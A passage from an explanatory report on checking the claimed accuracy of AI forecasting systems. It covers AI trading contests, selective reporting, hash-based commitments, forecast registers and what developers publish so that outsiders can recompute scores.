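Trading profits also depend on speed. Alexander points out that a person may need hours to find and study one mispriced bet, while an AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week. A mediocre forecaster that reads the news first may earn more than a better one that reads it an hour later. Competition can end the profits even if the forecasts don't get worse. Preseen's founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat his success because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

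Inside information is the most troubling source of profit. According to a January 2026 headline on Fortune's *Kalshi* page, an anonymous Polymarket trader made $400,000 betting on the downfall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Washington wanted answers. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) mentions suspected insider trading on military operations and manipulated temperature readings. Someone who reads a secret plan or tampers with a thermometer can profit without any ability to forecast. FutureSearch has its system avoid markets where insiders probably know the outcome, along with sports and cryptocurrency. This is sensible for a trader, but any profits would then be no evidence of the system's accuracy on those subjects.

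### Trading contests between AI models

Some organizers have given AI models equal amounts of money and let them trade. This reduces selection bias because the organizer publishes the results of every account, including those that lost money.

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, which the research firm Nof1 started in October 2025. Six models received $10,000 each to trade contracts on cryptocurrency prices for 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen gained 22.3%, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, and DeepSeek also made a profit. The four American models lost money. The final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* add up to about $42,300, down from the initial $60,000.

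*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test on prediction markets, again with six models and $10,000 of real money for each. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) ran a third contest, in which models traded currencies for six weeks.

| Contest | Length | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | 17 days | +22.3% (Qwen) | About −60% (GPT-5) |
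| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 57 days | −16.0% (GLM-4.7) | −30.8% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Prediction Arena, Polymarket | 4 weeks | 0% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | −2.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| HKU, currencies | 6 weeks | Nearly +10% (Qwen) | −15.1% (DeepSeek) |

Qwen's two wins are weaker evidence of skill than they appear. By the 1/*M* bound, a trader without an edge could have up to an 82% chance of being 22.3% ahead at some point, and any of the six models could have been the lucky one. DeepSeek came second in the first contest and last in HKU's, though the two contests may have used different versions of it.

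Grok 4.20 had an even sharper reversal. *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* (Gairola, 2026), citing a post on X, reports that it had just won a later season of Alpha Arena by trading shares. In Prediction Arena, an early version of the model was up 15.5% on Kalshi on February 6, after less than four weeks, and its developer could have truthfully announced a large profit then. By March 9, it had lost 20% of its original money.

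Measures such as account value and win rate follow accuracy only loosely, even if Zhang and colleagues are right that nobody can game them by adjusting prompts. In their Polymarket results, Grok 4.20 won 71% of its settled bets and lost 1.9% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won only 11% and lost 0.1%. The best result on Polymarket came from a model that never traded there. The researchers also told the models that they could profit from price movements by selling before the outcome, which requires predicting other traders more than events.

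Part of the loss on Kalshi, where the six models made 2,916 trades, probably came from trading costs. Buying and selling prices in prediction markets often differ by 2 to 5 cents, so a model that buys at 50 cents may be able to sell for only 48. Simulated trading can hide another problem, since simulated orders always succeeded while real orders often failed because nobody would trade at the model's price. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) adds that only real trading exposes a system to adverse selection, the tendency of other traders to accept an offer when they know something that makes it bad for the system. However, 2,144 of the 2,627 positions the paper reports on were simulated.

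These contests mostly tested general-purpose models from late 2025 and early 2026, so they don't contradict the claims of specialized developers. But newer models have also struggled. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) let nine leading models develop strategies for Chinese shares using data from 2022 and 2023, then tested one fixed strategy from each on data from 2024. GPT-6 Astra did best, but no model beat a portfolio that held equal amounts of every share. This was a backtest, but any leaked information about 2024 should have helped the models, so their failure is fairly convincing.

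### Funds that choose when to report

Investors have dealt with selective trading records for decades. Hedge funds, private investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions, report their returns to commercial databases voluntarily. A manager can run a new fund for two years, join a database if the results are good, and then add the earlier returns. If the results are bad, the manager can close the fund without ever reporting them. The economists Burton Malkiel and Atanu Saha found in 2005 that returns added later were several percentage points a year higher than returns reported at the time.

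The distortion can be large even if every reported return is correct. Suppose funds earn 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and only those above the average report. The database will then show an average return of about 13%.

Some very successful funds don't report either, because they have all the clients they want, and their absence lowers the reported average. An AI developer with a profitable trading system also has a reason to keep quiet, since publicity attracts competitors. Most public claims come from companies that also want to sell forecasts or raise money.

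### One account, named in advance

A developer could make its profits much more convincing by announcing a single account before the first trade. Suppose Larkfield deposits $1,000, promises to add no more money, and has the exchange confirm the balance. Without an edge, Larkfield would have at most a 5% chance of reaching $20,000. If Larkfield opened 20 such accounts and reported the best, the bound would be useless.

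A good system could pass this test in a reasonable time if the market made large enough mistakes. Suppose Larkfield finds events that the market prices at 50% but that have a 60% chance of happening, and stakes a fifth of its money each time, the fraction that gives the fastest long-run growth. Ignoring fees, it would need about 150 bets to multiply its money by 20. If the events had only a 55% chance, it would need about 600 bets, with a tenth of its money on each.

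The exchange would then do much of an outside scorer's work, including deciding disputed outcomes. The result would also apply only to the markets Larkfield chose to bet on. A customer with questions on other subjects would still need to see scored forecasts on those subjects.

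## What must be published for outsiders to check a score?

If a developer publishes enough for an outsider to repeat the whole evaluation, customers don't have to trust whoever scored the system's forecasts. The outsider needs more than the probabilities and outcomes, because most distortions arise before anyone calculates the average score.

| What the developer publishes | What a stranger can detect |
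|---|---|
| Every question, with its exact wording, source and deadline | Questions that someone wrote or reworded after the event |
| The larger list the questions came from, and the rule for choosing them | Subjects left out because the system does badly on them |
| Every forecast, with a time that the developer can't alter | Forecasts made or changed after the news came out |
| Missing and withdrawn forecasts | Skipping hard questions |
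| The system's version, language model and search tools | A test of something other than the product on sale, or a model that already knew the outcomes |
| Any market price or human forecast the system saw | Copying |
| Each outcome, with the evidence and its date | Generous decisions about what happened |
| Annulled questions, with reasons | Annulling the failures |
| The scoring code and the baseline's forecasts | Wrong sums, or a weak baseline |

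The scoring code needs to include the rule for missing forecasts because that rule can change a score a lot. In ForecastBench's original design, a model that skipped a market question received the crowd's forecast. Karger and colleagues conceded that this might look too generous, but they didn't want to reward teams for copying prices from the market's website. The benchmark now enters 50% instead. If the crowd gave an event 90% and it happened, the penalty for a skipped question would be 0.01 under the old rule and 0.25 under the new one.

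Each published outcome needs a date because official statistics change. ForecastBench resolves its dataset questions using the latest available figures, so two people who recompute a score a month apart can get different scores even if neither makes a mistake.

The developer doesn't need to publish the system's code, prompts or written reasoning, because outsiders can recompute a score without them. During the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a partnership between a university laboratory and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, collected forecasts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths. By May 2022 it held more than 6,600 files from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, and it had placed no restrictions on the information or code behind them. A separate team was still able to score the models for *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19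 Epidemiological Models*, downloading the files every Sunday evening and updating its own scores.

### Proving a date without showing the forecast

A developer may want to keep a forecast secret until the event is over but still prove that it made the forecast beforehand. It can do this with a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint:

1. The developer puts its forecasts in a file, along with a long random string that it keeps secret.
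2. It runs the file through the hash function. Changing a single digit in the file would produce a completely different fingerprint.
3. It publishes the fingerprint and has a third party record the date.
4. After the events, it releases the file. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and check that it matches.

The random string prevents guessing. Without it, a file containing one forecast in whole percentages would have just 101 possible versions, and a rival could compute all 101 fingerprints and see which one matched.

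The third party is needed because a developer can change the date on its own website. *RFC 3161* (Adams, 2001) describes an internet standard in which an outside service certifies that data existed before a particular time.

The hash function must also make it practically impossible to find two files with the same fingerprint. Otherwise, a forecaster could publish one fingerprint and later reveal whichever matching file turned out to be right. In November 2007, three cryptographers demonstrated this by publishing a fingerprint as supposed proof that they had predicted the winner of the 2008 US presidential election. *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, 2007) explains that they had made 12 files with that fingerprint, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton. Each match took less than two days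 to compute.

Stevens and colleagues wanted to show that people should stop using MD5, an old hash function with a known weakness. A developer today should choose a newer function and could also publish fingerprints from two unrelated functions, since anyone trying to cheat would then need different files whose fingerprints match under both.

### Committing to twenty files

Even a perfect hash function can't show how many other files a developer has made. The same problem arose with a Twitter account that appeared to have predicted the 2014 World Cup final, including a German win in extra time and a goal by Mario Götze. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) describes how anyone could do this. The owner of a locked account posts every plausible result, deletes the wrong ones after the match and unlocks the account. *Multiple testing, evidence,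 and football* (2014), by the statistician Thomas Lumley, points out that a dated post proves that someone made a prediction, but not that it was their only one. Lumley would have been more impressed by a prediction of Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semifinal, because few people would have included that score among their guesses.

With fingerprints, a developer can cheat without deleting anything, because an unopened fingerprint doesn't show what forecasts are in the file. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Larkfield could commit to a file for each combination in an afternoon and later open the one with a perfect record. On a longer list, it could commit to one file from each of twenty versions of its system. If the versions were no better than the baseline and erred independently, the best would still beat the baseline by about 0.028 on 100 questions,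 under the same assumptions as before.

A public register of forecasts would solve this. Before each test, Larkfield would enter the system's name, the questions, the fingerprint and the date by which it would open the file. If it missed that date, the register's operator would mark the entry as failed. Anyone could then see that Larkfield had made 20 entries and opened only one of the files. The operator would need to know who was behind each entry, because otherwise Larkfield could make the other 19 under different names.

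Scientists already run similar registers in several fields, usually by collecting the forecasts themselves:

- The COVID-19 hub accepted several versions of a model from one team, but for *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, only the version that the team had named in advance as its primary model was eligible.
- The Ecological Forecasting Initiative runs a contest in which every model needs a unique registered name, as its submission instructions explain. Its public archive, Ecological Forecasting Initiative (2023), contains all the forecasts and their scores.
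- Earthquake researchers submitted 18 five-year forecasts for Italy to a testing center at ETH Zurich for an experiment that began in August 2009, according to *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010). The organization behind the experiment keeps an inventory of models and publishes the test standards, as *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) explains.

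General research registries are less suitable because they allow too much secrecy. On the Open Science Framework, nobody can edit or delete a registration, and a withdrawn one leaves basic information behind. But researchers can keep a registration private for up to four years, according to *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*, and an AI forecaster may be obsolete long before then. AsPredicted lets registrations stay private until the researchers choose to reveal them. *The paper is the preregistration of the replication* points out that someone could register three papers there and write only the one with the most impressive results.

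A register also needs reliable funding. The Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing* says keeping OSF in its current form would require raising $4–5 million a year, which the center doesn't expect to get. A register of small text files should cost far less, but it has to last until its forecasts resolve, which can take years.

### What organizers and developers release

ForecastBench comes closest to the full list. According to Bastani and colleagues, the organizers release each team's forecasts soon after the deadline and start publishing the resolved ones after 14 days. The released data also include the questions, outcomes and human forecasts. The superforecasters' file lists search terms and web pages they used. Anyone may reuse the code and data under open licenses, according to a presentation of the benchmark (ForecastBench, 2025). But teams don't have to release their systems' code,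 and they can stay anonymous.

Metaculus publishes its scoring method, the results with margins of error, the full prompt that its own bots use for yes-or-no questions, and links to code and data. It identifies the professionals only as "Pro A" to "Pro J". The makers of competing bots decide how much to reveal. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, is closed-source. Metaculus shares its maker's description of the bot but does not vouch that it explains the bot's success. The highest-ranked bot with public code, nostreambot, came 11th.

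Developers tend to say less about their commercial systems. The Forecasting Research Institute outlines Cassi's system, which searches for information, makes several forecasts and has another model combine them. Torchcast told the institute only that it used a "proprietary multi-agent architecture" with a mix of its own and commercial models. These descriptions are too vague for anyone to rebuild the systems, but outsiders can still check the scores because the forecasts on ForecastBench are public.

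Some developers have released data that lets others repeat a backtest. FutureSearch published 1,417 questions with their criteria, the research its system used, its forecasts and the outcomes. *Raw Dataset from "Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models"*, by Danny Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, contains the questions behind their 2024 system, with background, resolution criteria and dates. But outsiders can't tell from such datasets how many other tests the developer ran.

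### What one outsider could check

The analysis of price-copying on ForecastBench shows how much a stranger can do with good data. Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, downloaded 2,065 files with 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions. He could then reproduce the superforecasters' published score:

- Their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173.
- The benchmark adds the market's average score over the whole pool of questions, 0.0769, which gives 0.0596.
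- Its index is 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or about 75.6, the same as the published figure.

Dominus also found that the public leaderboard file had switched metrics without changing its column names. It contained Brier scores, for which lower is better, until March 4, 2026, and the Brier Index, for which higher is better, after that. Anyone who plotted the whole series would have seen a spurious jump. He could locate the change because the organizers had kept all 239 versions of the file.

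Missing information limited his analysis in two places. One anonymous system among the leading entries gave forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. He couldn't tell whether it had copied the supplied price, looked up a newer one or reached the same answer independently, because outside teams don't publish what information they give their systems. He could also match only 106 of the 273 leaderboard entries to their forecast files by name. A permanent label for each entry would solve the second problem. ECMWF's AI weather contest gives every forecast an identifier based on the team's name and the model's number, according to *Submitting a Forecast*, an ECMWF guide.

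Dominus writes that the institute had already disclosed every effect he describes. But he could measure how large the effects were without asking for permission, and he published his method, so others can check his measurements.

### The costs of openness

Publishing a forecast before the event lets rivals copy it. Metaculus avoids this by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. ForecastBench publishes forecasts only after the deadline, so rivals can't copy them in the current round. But a forecast about 2030 may still be useful to a rival the next day.

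A public forecast can also move the market price used as its baseline. Suppose the price implies 60%, Larkfield announces 80%, and traders push the price up to 75%. If the event happens, Larkfield's squared error is 0.04. The market's is 0.16 at the old price but 0.0625 at the new one, so Larkfield's lead shrinks from 0.12 to 0.0225 because traders believed its forecast. The scorer should record the price before the forecast becomes public. If Larkfield had bought contracts at 60 cents before its announcement, it could also sell them at 75 cents and profit even if the event never happened.

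Delaying release until after the event solves both problems, but opening each forecast as soon as its question resolves would make early scores misleading. Suppose that 100 events each have a 20% chance of happening within a year. After six months, about ten have happened, and none of the others can resolve "no" yet. On those ten questions, an honest forecaster who said 20% scores 0.64 (lower is better), while someone who said 90% every time scores 0.01. By the end of the year, the honest forecaster averages about 0.16 and the other about 0.65. Developers should open and score questions in batches, once every deadline in the batch has passed.

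Released questions can also end up in the training data of new language models. This ruins them for backtests but does little harm to a live benchmark that issues new questions every two weeks. Karger and colleagues encourage researchers to train models on their data, and the human forecasters agreed to this possibility before taking part.

Client secrecy is harder to handle because the question itself may be confidential. If a company asks whether its main supplier will go bankrupt, publishing the question could damage the supplier, even years later. The developer could instead give a named auditor access to the forecasts under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would publish the number of forecasts, the score and the baseline's score.

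The auditor would need some assurance that the records were complete. Larkfield could number its forecasts, include in each record the fingerprint of the one before, and publish the latest fingerprint every week. If it later deleted forecast 212, record 213 would no longer contain the fingerprint of the record before it. Repairing record 213 would change every later fingerprint, including those already public. An auditor could detect that change, but Larkfield could still keep a second log that it never mentioned, so it would have to register the log in advance. The public would also have to trust the auditor, which raises the problem of who hires and pays them.

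A copy of the system is less useful to an auditor than records of its forecasts. A copy can be enough for an earthquake model that runs on stored data. But an AI forecaster may depend on web pages that change and on another company's language model, which that company can withdraw, so running last year's code may not reproduce last year's forecasts.

### Can full release make self-scoring credible?

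FiveThirtyEight, a US news site known for its election and sports forecasts, graded its own forecasts. From 2019, a page on the site compared its probabilities with outcomes, and readers could download the data. Outsiders could also compare the forecasts with other baselines. *Downloading Experiment Datasets*, a guide to one research project's data, explains how to get baseball betting odds and the site's baseball forecasts.

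Baseball suits this especially well because the league decides which games take place. A full regular season has 2,430 games, so anyone can count the forecasts and see if any are missing. Newspapers report the results, so FiveThirtyEight could not resolve games in its own favor. With forecasts dated before each game, an outside scorer would have added little.

But a complete file doesn't prove when the forecasts were made. FiveThirtyEight's baseball file went back to 1871, more than a century before the site existed, so anyone who scored the whole file would mostly be scoring a backtest, meaning calculations about games already played. ABC News closed the site in March 2025, which is another reason to keep records somewhere other than the forecaster's own website.

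Weather researchers also allow some self-scoring. Developers can submit forecasts to WeatherBench 2, a public comparison of weather models, or run its public evaluation code themselves. The project supplies the weather data that count as the truth, so everyone uses the same outcomes. According to its instructions, scores calculated on grids of different resolution may not be comparable, so even honest developers using the same code need to agree on the settings.

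If an AI developer releases everything, its arithmetic and most of the outcomes it records can be as trustworthy as an outsider's, and more trustworthy than those of an outsider who keeps the data private. Full release does less to protect against a biased choice of questions. Readers can see that Larkfield asked only about commodity prices, but they can't work out how it would have done on elections. An outsider should therefore choose the questions.

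Releasing the forecasts also doesn't prove that an AI system made them. Larkfield's staff could correct the worst ones by hand before the deadline. Karger and colleagues originally gave teams 1,000 questions and 24 hours partly to make manual forecasting impractical. With today's 500 questions, one person would have less than three minutes for each, but a few employees could still change the twenty forecasts that looked most doubtful. Only someone who watched the system run, or ran it themselves, could rule this out.

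Finally, errors in public data don't harm a developer's reputation if nobody looks for them. ForecastBench is famous enough to attract volunteers such as Dominus, but nobody may ever read a small start-up's files. The start-up could give strangers a reason to check by offering a reward for every error that changes its score. This would cost little if its records were accurate.
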